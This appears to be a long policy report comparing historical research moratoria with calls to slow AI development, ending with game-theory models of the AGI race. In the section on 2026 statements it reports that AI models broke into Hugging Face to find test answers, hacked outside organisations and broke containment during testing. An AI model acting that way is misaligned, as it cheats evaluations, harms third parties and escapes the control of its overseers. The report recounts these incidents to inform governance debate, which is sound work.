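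Everyone seems to have complied with the halt, but the signers always intended to resume, and they judged for themselves whether they had met their own conditions. Their unanimous agreement to end it is therefore weak evidence about the risk. In *End of moratorium on influenza H5N1 research* (virology.ws, 2013), one virologist called the halt ill-conceived, a move "to quell the growing concern".

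Public concern continued, and in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and two other viruses. These studies give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing projects case by case. Projects by Fouchier and Kawaoka were among the first approved.

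Rules tightened again after the Covid-19 pandemic. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) banned federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which it defined by seven possible outcomes. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The ban does not yet cover privately funded research, though institutions that take federal money must report any such dangerous work they know of.

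Microbiologists objected strongly to the US policy on high-risk pathogen research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes their American professional society as warning that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Huxiu's Chinese article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that about half of the 40 projects officials had suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis. In the same article, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could prove either too loose or too strict. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance.

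In 2012, researchers stopped a small set of experiments that they understood well. The ban that officials wrote in 2026 is broad, and many scientists cannot tell what it covers. The pandemic explains much of this change. Still, researchers who end their own restraint before persuading outsiders risk having someone else write the next restrictions.

### Heritable genome editing, 2015 to the present

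Editing an embryo's genes changes every cell of the resulting child, who can pass the changes on. The Genetic Literacy Project's *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing* (2015) reports that a UNESCO panel called for a halt to such editing in October 2015. That December, an international summit organised by American, British and Chinese scientific academies declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate. The summit said that laboratory research on embryos could continue.

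The conditions soon became less clear. In 2017 the US academies reported that trials might be permissible under strict criteria, and dropped the requirement of broad consensus. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had cited the 2017 report to support his plans. Several foreign scientists had known or suspected what he was doing, but none alerted the public. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA and chaired the 2018 summit where He spoke, called the affair a failure of self-regulation.

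A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on the clinical use of heritable gene editing. They proposed that nations commit to a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each could decide for itself whether to allow it, provided it gave public notice and consulted others. No treaty followed. Some scientists thought a moratorium would be hard to lift, and others thought existing laws were enough.

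Most of the world has nevertheless kept to the norm. A 2020 review of 96 countries' policies found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions. None explicitly allowed it. A third summit, in 2023, still considered the practice unacceptable, and in 2025 three organisations representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. But commercial pressure is growing. That same year an American start-up, Preventive, announced about $30 million in funding to study whether embryo editing could be safe.

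He Jiankui needed only a small team and an ordinary fertility laboratory, and the world found out mainly because he registered his trial and wanted recognition. Someone who broke the rules without seeking recognition might have gone unnoticed for years.

### Mirror life, 2024 to the present

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but living things use almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and that its natural predators might be unable to eat it, so it could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They published a 299-page technical report with the warning.

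Some of the signers had been trying to create mirror life themselves. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million for work towards mirror cells as recently as 2019, and that Chinese and European funders had supported related projects. In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (2025), Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman wrote that they knew of no researchers still pursuing the goal, and estimated that a concerted effort would cost $500 million to $1 billion. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) repeats the usual estimate that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

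Cuéllar and colleagues argue that mirror bacteria should be easier to prevent than nuclear weapons were, because nobody has the technology yet and it would bring few benefits. The most obvious use for the bacteria would be to produce mirror molecules for medicines, but chemists can already make those molecules without them.

Scientists and institutions have agreed to a good deal since the warning:

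- Several American funders have promised not to support attempts to create mirror life.
- Participants at the 2025 Asilomar conference signed a statement that nobody should create it unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. A statement needed support from only 10% of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, so the conference as a whole did not necessarily agree.
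- UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.
- The US funding ban of July 2026 covers the "creation of mirror organisms", a point that the government made in a footnote.

No government had passed a law against the research by September 2026, Huxiu reports. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a British biosecurity expert, told Ireland in February he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium even on work that leads directly to mirror life.

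Research that might make mirror life easier to create is the harder problem, because some of the intermediate steps would also help drug manufacturers and scientists disagree about where to stop. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that Gérard Escher, an adviser to a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, prefers a few narrow red lines to a sweeping framework. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States start on legislation and treaties now because they take so long. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* likewise urges international guardrails well before anyone can create such organisms.

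The evidence that mirror life is dangerous also has gaps. Early simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on a mirror bacterium, but Ireland describes the evidence that it could evade immune systems as less certain. Fady wants laboratories to test this, which they could do without making progress towards creating mirror life.

Mirror life is the most encouraging of the five cases because people who could have led the work gave it up before anyone succeeded. But the norm has never been seriously tested, because nobody can create mirror life yet or stands to make a fortune by trying.

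### When self-restraint has held

The table compares these cases with AGI.

| Case | Capable groups | Money at stake | Visibility of violations | Substitutes | Clarity of the hazard | Condition for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission (1939) | Two teams at first, soon many | Funding for nuclear power research | High, since the limit was on publication | Private exchange of results | Low: leading physicists doubted a bomb | Certainty that publishing would do no harm |
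| Recombinant DNA | Few, but growing quickly | Little as yet | Fairly high, since researchers wanted to publish | Other experiments in the field | Low: a plausible but untested danger | An assessment of the hazards |
| H5N1 influenza | A few specialised laboratories | Mainly research grants | Fairly high, for the same reason | Other influenza research | Disputed | Public explanation and government review |
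| Heritable genome editing | Many fertility and genetics laboratories | Small, but growing | Low | Embryo testing, for most couples | High on safety, disputed on ethics | Safety and broad social consensus |
| Mirror life | None yet | Little: high costs and few expected profits | Uncertain | Chemical synthesis of mirror molecules | Fairly high, with important tests still to do | Convincing evidence that the risk is not severe |
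| AGI | A few companies, with others close behind | Trillions of dollars in company value | Partial | Specialised AI, for some purposes | Disputed | For superintelligence, scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |

Clear evidence of a hazard seems to matter less than one might expect. In 1974, biologists stopped particular experiments over a danger that nobody had demonstrated and that turned out to be small. They were able to do so because they were giving up only a few months of that work. Joliot's team, by contrast, thought that waiting would lose them both the credit for being first and the money for their next project.

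Restraint has also held best when the people proposing it were the ones who would have done the work, and when a funder or journal could penalise anyone who carried on. Szilard had neither advantage in France. A year later, Breit had the support of journal editors, and he also protected his colleagues' claims to their discoveries. Having few capable groups helped only when all of them joined, since a single refusal defeated the plan in 1939.

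Time limits made agreement easier but also limited what it achieved, since the recombinant DNA and influenza researchers both resumed their work. Of the five cases, only genome editing, where many countries have backed the norm with law, may show scientists permanently giving up something they believed to be highly valuable. But five famous cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. Researchers who quietly decide against a dangerous project seldom leave a record, so voluntary restraint may be more common than these cases suggest.

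### How AGI compares

An agreement to hold back AGI would be easier in one clear respect, because only a few companies can train frontier models. But their closest competitors are not far behind, and some release open-weight models. A pact among the leaders could therefore fail in the same way Szilard's did.

The financial obstacles to holding back research are by far the greatest for AGI. The influenza researchers paused certain experiments for a year but kept their jobs and laboratories, whereas Anthropic's enormous valuation depends on the company continuing to build better models. Governments also have less leverage over companies than over university biologists, because a company with private investors doesn't need research grants. Likewise, the American gain-of-function ban doesn't cover privately funded work.

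Violations of an AGI moratorium would be harder to spot than in most of the biological cases. A biologist who breaks a moratorium usually has to publish to benefit from it, but a company can profit from a better model without explaining how it works. Large data centres are difficult to hide, but outsiders can't easily tell what is running inside them, whereas nuclear inspectors have physical material to look for.

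Specialised systems can do some of what people want from AGI, such as predicting the shape of a protein or reading a scan. But many investors are paying for a system that can do most kinds of work, and no collection of narrow tools would fully replace that. Mirror life is much easier to do without, since chemistry already supplies most of what anyone wanted from it.

AI researchers are roughly as divided over the dangers of their research as biologists were in 1974 or 2012. The recombinant DNA case suggests that such disagreement need not prevent a short, inexpensive pause. Disagreement is a much bigger obstacle to a long pause that costs investors billions.

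How to decide when restraint should end may be the most neglected problem. The Future of Life Institute's two conditions for lifting a prohibition on superintelligence closely resemble those that the 2015 summit set for genome editing. The summit gave nobody the authority to decide when its conditions had been met, and within two years an influential report had weakened one of them. The biologists of 1974 set themselves the more modest task of assessing the hazards, and completed it at a single conference. Campaigners who want restraint on AI to last would have to name a body, preferably one that the companies don't control, to judge whether the conditions have been met.

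### Where the comparison fails

The biologists could stop a few risky experiments without stopping the rest of biology. Dangerous and ordinary work are harder to separate in AI, because a model that gets better at programming for customers also gets better at AI research. A moratorium might miss the dangerous work unless it were broad enough to halt much of the industry.

The biologists also acted before many people depended on the technology. There were no recombinant medicines in 1974, and nobody has a use for mirror bacteria today. Companies and individuals already use AI every day, so a pause would have to either leave existing models in service or withdraw them from people who rely on them. People would accept the first option much more readily, but it would leave companies with plenty of revenue and a strong incentive to resume training.

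Fission is the closest parallel in one respect, since governments saw it as a source of military power, as many now see AI. It is also the least encouraging, because the threat of war led physicists to build the bomb as well as to accept secrecy they had rejected a year earlier. If American and Chinese scientists come to see each other's work mainly as a military threat, they may become more willing to keep secrets but less willing to slow down.

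In other respects, AI is easier to restrain than the comparison suggests. He Jiankui could work in an ordinary fertility laboratory, but a frontier AI company needs enormous quantities of specialised chips and electricity, which only a few suppliers can provide. Many AI scientists also want governments involved. The molecular biologists of the 1970s generally hoped regulating themselves would keep Congress away, whereas the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government for help.

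## What have AI scientists jointly asked for, and what followed?

AI scientists have been signing joint statements about the dangers of their field since 2015. At first they asked for more research, which few people opposed. Later some asked AI companies to stop training their best models. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of such companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible.

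### Research and principles, 2015–2017

In January 2015, after a meeting in Puerto Rico, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. Signers included Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who later won the Turing Award. Signing didn't require them to give anything up, and many stood to benefit from new research money. Few later statements have led so directly to what their signers wanted. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, and by July it had awarded about $7 million to 37 projects.

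Two years later the institute held a conference at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. Participants drafted principles and kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported. One is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another is that systems that improve themselves recursively should be under strict control. Hassabis, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI signed, and California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018. But the principles did not define "strict" or name anyone to enforce them, and all three men later led companies in the kind of race the participants had hoped to avoid.

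### A pause letter and a warning, 2023

The institute's letter of March 2023 went much further, calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Thousands of scientists and technology leaders signed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial intelligence is facing a crisis of control*. The total eventually passed 30,000. Bengio and Russell signed, but Hinton, who still worked for Google, did not. LeCun said he disagreed with the letter's premise.

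Musk was the only leader of an AI company to sign the letter, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an online guide. He was setting up xAI at the time and announced it in July. No leading company paused, and Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no measures. This time Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed, as did Hinton, who had just left Google. LeCun and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not sign.

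The two statements appeared about two months apart, so the company heads' beliefs about AI probably changed little in between. They were willing to say publicly that their technology might kill everyone, but not to stop training it for six months.

### Red lines and a prohibition, 2025

More than 200 people, including former heads of state, diplomats and scientists, signed the call for red lines in September 2025. The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* lists an OpenAI co-founder and Anthropic's chief information security officer among them. The heads of those companies did not sign. The signers asked governments to agree on the limits by the end of 2026, with ways to enforce them. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* describes a suggested route in which nations draft the lines, scientists publish standards that others can verify, international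 forums endorse them, and a binding treaty follows.

The call gave examples of red lines but left governments to choose them, so signers did not have to agree on where any line should go. As of early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, governments had not reached an agreement on red lines.

Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* reported that the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence had more than 850 early signers. More than 100,000 people later added their names. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, but no leader of an AI company had signed by the end of October.

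News reports described the request inaccurately. Digital Watch called it both a pause and a slowdown, although the signers wanted a ban with no end date. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) described it as a demand to suspend work on AGI, but the statement concerned only superintelligence. The ban would still allow a company to build a system that was only as good as skilled people. Most of the public will hear a journalist's summary rather than the wording that organisers may have negotiated with signers.

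### *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026

By 2026, many of the people building AI models were among those asking for help. *Pacing the Frontier* was published on 28 July with 1,134 signers, a number that eventually reached 1,386. The signers wrote that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing this work, but did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and said "they don't want a pause".

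The companies' most senior scientists signed:

- Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer
- Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic
- Shane Legg, chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind
- Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI
- John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines
- Edward Hughes, chief scientist of Inherent

Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, also signed. Sutskever commented on *Pacing the Frontier* that the plan would work only if it was international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse." OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, but Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) did not. Of the first 1,134 signers, 1,116 worked for four American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The statement therefore could not show whether scientists at Chinese companies wanted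 the same tools.

The statement came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had hacked into three organisations, as early as April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. The statement's organisers had probably started before the disclosure, since they could hardly have collected over a thousand signatures from rival companies in so few days. The statement also concerns automated research, not escaped models. But the incident made the request seem more urgent. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz wrote that before the break-in he would have called it premature to force companies to slow down, but that the industry was now at or near a critical point.

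Mowshowitz attributes the large number of signatures partly to the wording. The drafters separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, wrote "pacing" instead of "pause", and did not name the worst dangers, so signers could want quite different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. A colleague who posts as viemccoy wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping", and promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

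Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the drafters had conceded too much. He objected especially to their opening remark that a better future "is not guaranteed", because experts' estimates of the chance of destroying civilisation range from 2% to over 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, officials would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening remark was too soft, but thought a blunter letter would have lost signers. They can both be right, because Soares was judging how accurately the letter described the danger, while Mowshowitz was considering whether it would build a coalition.

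Other critics attacked the request itself. In The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the economist Christian Catalini asks why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. The signers shared that worry, which is why they asked for an international effort, but they gave no reason to expect China to join. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said of the companies' leaders, "They could just stop." He ignores what a company would lose by stopping alone. Companies can still do some useful things alone, though, and Schulman urged them to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

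Not all of the industry wanted new controls. On 24 July Jensen Huang shared a letter in which more than 50 companies argued that open-weight models are essential to American leadership in AI. Meta supported the letter, and four days later its chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The same day Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

### What company heads endorsed in September

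The company heads' agreement on 12 September was a series of endorsements, not a jointly drafted statement. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published his essay on pacing at 10 a.m., Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed early in the afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening, Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz writes that Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the March 2023 letter.

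A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon's resignation had drawn wide attention to the risk. Legislators were asking to stay in session to respond, and the company heads may have hoped to influence any new rules. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Slowing down would have been evidence of sincerity, but a sincere company might still have refused because it feared falling behind its rivals.

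The most concrete promise was to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Nobody committed to a particular speed of AI development. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

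Within a week, more than 100 AI experts signed a letter calling for more independent oversight of the most advanced companies (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*). Later in September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House, committing to voluntary safety measures with no formal enforcement.

### Containment standards and a statement against Anthropic

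On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards for AI capable of cyberattacks, arguing that voluntary commitments were not enough (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, Reuters, 2026). They wanted developers to adopt strict containment at once, while governments worked on formal rules, and to keep advanced models cut off from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. The body would also keep a register of serious security incidents and eventually publish it.

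Hinton and Bengio signed the letter, and nearly 70 of the signers were Canadian. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor, said the group wrote it because models were "breaking containment during testing", according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists* (2026). LeCun did not sign, although the request fits his view that the escapes were engineering failures, and a scientist can support better sandboxes without supporting an international regulator.

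Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, had already proposed an international "technology stability board" two weeks before, which would test models and collect incident reports. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had said on 9 October that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems.

The year's last big statement targeted a single company, Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing "to build it first", and of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the organisers' more specific charges that in February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it presented self-improvement to investors as a major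 advantage.

The signers were unusually mixed. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Soares, and the heads of several groups campaigning for a pause signed, but so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to accelerate AI, and Thomas Dietterich, the critic of the 2023 survey. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signers, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

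The signatories could agree because the statement does not specify what Anthropic should do. People who want the company to stop can sign it, as can people who want it to drop its safety branding. The share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion. The statement might make safety pledges harder to abandon, but it might also lead other companies to make fewer of them.

### The weaker the request, the broader the support

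The table compares the statements by what they would require of developers and whether leaders of AI companies supported them.

| Statement | Would developers have to slow down? | Support from company leaders | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research letter, January 2015 | No | Hassabis and others | About $7 million in research grants |
| Asilomar Principles, January 2017 | No | Hassabis, Musk and Altman | A resolution in California, but no enforcement |
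| Pause letter, March 2023 | Yes, for at least six months | Musk | No leading company paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | Politicians began repeating the warning |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | Only where a limit applied | Some senior staff | No agreement by early December 2026 |
| Superintelligence prohibition, October 2025 | Yes, indefinitely | None by the end of October 2025 | No ban |
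| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Not yet | Amodei, Sutskever and many chief scientists | Endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Company heads' agreement, September 2026 | Yes, by an unstated amount | Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis | Promises to admit outside evaluators |
| Containment letter, October 2026 | Possibly, while they met the standards | None reported | No international body by early December |
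| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | It does not say | No head of a leading rival among the prominent signers | The share sale went ahead |

Company leaders have generally supported statements that asked for little, or for action later. Even when they agreed to slow down in September 2026, they did not say by how much. *AISN #78* mentions a similar declaration in July, in which more than 200 participants in an assembly of Nobel laureates called for efforts to enable a coordinated slowdown. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google joined more than 100 companies in asking for a worldwide effort on cyber defence, although the companies predicted much more widespread attacks within months (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*).

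The pause letter and the call for a prohibition ask for much more than *Pacing the Frontier*, but they have far more signers because anybody could sign them. Most of those signers would not have had to stop their own work. Broad support therefore matters more to a campaigner who wants to impress voters than to one who needs a few companies to comply.

People may also decline to sign a strong request for reasons other than its strength. The March 2023 letter had a vague threshold, and critics disliked its emphasis on hypothetical dangers. Organisers also choose their wording with particular signers in mind, so the support they expect partly determines what they ask for. The contrast between March and May 2023 is the best evidence that the request itself matters, because the same company heads responded to both.

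The requests people are willing to sign can also change. Altman and Amodei did not join the 2023 call for a pause, but in 2026 both said the pace should slow. By then, models had become much more capable, and some had escaped from their developers' control. Another serious incident could lead some people to accept a stricter request that they would reject today.

Vague wording postpones a dispute that any binding agreement would have to settle. Gao and viemccoy could sign the same text in July, but they would probably disagree about the first treaty that delayed a model.

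### What a signature shows

Signing a public statement can require almost nothing. Early versions of the March 2023 list included false entries for LeCun and China's president, Xi Jinping, because the website let people enter any name. A genuine signature on the extinction statement showed that the signer was willing to express concern in public, but not that they would accept a lower salary or a later product launch.

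A company head who signs may be expressing a sincere belief, but may also be trying to reassure employees, influence regulation or avoid blame. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* was probably easier for employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose employers endorsed it, than for employees of Meta, whose chief executive was criticising such warnings. The signatures of Zhao and of Dawn Song, Meta's vice president for AI research, are therefore better evidence of conviction than most. Some employees evidently expected repercussions, since 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names from the public list. Hinton's silence until he left Google suggests that others may not sign for the same reason.

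Mowshowitz quotes a count of signers as a share of each company's staff.

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The differences between companies could reflect employees' beliefs, managers' attitudes, or how hard organisers worked at each one. The staff totals are rough and presumably include many people who do no research. About 96% of staff had not signed within a day of publication, but some may never have seen the letter. Mowshowitz notes that well-known researchers signed at a much higher rate. The letter therefore shows that concern is common among senior scientists, but not what most employees think.

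None of the signers promised to do anything differently. Ilse, the hypothetical researcher, could sign the letter and keep making models more capable without being a hypocrite, because she would be asking for the assurance about her rivals that she lacks. Signers of these statements were not asked to promise to stop work if a majority at each competing company did the same. Such a promise would be much better evidence of whether researchers would change their own work.

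### Did any letter change conduct or law?

The 2015 letter clearly changed what some researchers worked on, because money came with it. Cases in which a letter made a company slow down are much harder to find. Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do, but he gave that interview the day before Amodei's essay appeared. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had also partly halted its work in order to fix its own misbehaving models, but it didn't need a petition to learn of that problem.

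The promises about evaluators are a real change in conduct if the companies keep them. They have not obviously slowed AI development, since METR found that it has sped up at Anthropic.

The extinction statement had some political influence. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament in September 2023. Two months later, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. But ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, so governments might have met anyway.

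Laws are even harder to trace to letters. The EU was already negotiating its AI Act when the pause letter appeared, and the final law placed extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is more precise than the letter's "more powerful than GPT-4", but the law does not stop anyone from training a larger model. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

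In the summer of 2026, members of Congress introduced two bills closer to what the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted. The Frontier Act would let the government suspend work on a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to ensure they could shut down their systems. Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the second bill, linked it to the letter. Both bills concern American companies, whereas the letter asked for an international effort. The break-in at Hugging Face also gave legislators a reason to act, independent of the letter.

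Letters have been more successful at changing how people discuss restraint. In 2023 the public argument was about a "pause", a word that most company heads would not accept. When Altman endorsed Amodei's essay in September 2026, he used the phrase "pace the frontier", which had appeared in the title of a statement by more than a thousand employees that July.

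## Why is a slowdown hard to keep even when most people want it?

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that going slower would buy much-needed time, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps explain how people can agree about a danger and still add to it.

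### Two versions of the race

The table shows two versions of a hypothetical situation in which two developers can each either hold back or race. The numbers show what each developer would gain, and higher is better.

| What they do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| Only one races | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |

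In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer whose rival holds back gets 5 points by racing and 4 by holding back too. If the rival races, the developer gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 4. Telling them that they would do better if both held back doesn't help, because they already know that.

The assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, changes only the payoff for racing alone, which drops to 3, perhaps because a developer that wins in a hurry may lose control of what it has built. Each developer now does best by restraining itself if the other does and racing if the other races, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the rival restrains itself with probability *p*, restraint yields 4*p* on average and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Restraint is worthwhile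 when *p* is at least 2/3. Two developers that want to stop will therefore both race if each is only 60% sure that the other will stop.

Inspections can make restraint rational even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, and that both sides race if they do. Cheating yields 5 if undetected and 2 if caught, an average of 5 − 3*d*. Restraint yields 4, so cheating has no advantage once *d* reaches 1/3.

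If inspectors catch exactly a third of cheats, restraint is worthwhile only for a developer that is certain its rival is complying. Better inspection reduces the trust required because it protects the honest side from falling behind. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a developer needs to be at least 67% sure of its rival's compliance, and if they catch 90%, only about 11% sure. These figures assume that inspectors, whatever technical methods they use, discover cheating early enough for the other side to catch up.

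### Which game is the race to AGI?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation where everyone might be safer if all slowed down together, but anyone who slows alone risks losing. Both games fit this description. They differ in whether a developer that was sure its rivals had stopped would still want to race.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an arms control agreement would be "extremely unstable" around the arrival of superintelligence, because the first to break it could gain a decisive advantage. The 2026 blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies that this depends on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing alone becomes worse than nobody building superintelligence when the chance of catastrophe reaches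 10%. That threshold falls to 1% if catastrophe is 99 times as bad, and rises to 50% if it is only equally bad.

The post treats going without superintelligence as no loss. One reader objected that superintelligence could let an individual leader live almost forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who believed that would accept a higher risk.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, works out when two countries face a prisoner's dilemma and when they face an assurance game. A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of being first, but any acceleration exposes both countries to an expected loss *c*. Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. Accelerating alone then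 gains the country 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, before subtracting *c*. If *c* is below 1.6, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is above 1.6, they face an assurance game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, similarly concludes that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

Abraham and colleagues also model the countries choosing repeatedly until one develops AGI. As long as steady development is more profitable than a mutual rush, a country that cheats loses future profits. But it has less to lose as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds of cooperation remain. If this is right, agreements are easiest to keep when AGI is far off, which is also when they seem least urgent.

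*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumption that people use to justify a race, which is that superintelligence would bring decisive military power. If so, rivals would have reason to attack a project before it succeeded. Losing control of the system would threaten even the country that built it, and whoever did control it could overthrow their own government. The paper concludes that states face a trust dilemma, in which each does best if both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. In its example, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1/9 chance that its rival will too, so the paper argues that verification could be far from perfect. These numbers are only illustrative, and a state that thought a rival's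 victory would be much worse than a mutual race would need much more assurance.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin with a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs. They lower the payoff for a mutual race because it would be so dangerous. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, because rivals could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing now ties with restraint if the rival holds back and is still better if the rival races, so a developer with any doubt about its rival would race. Their more persuasive point is that a country can influence its rival's choice, because racing convinces the rival that it must race too.

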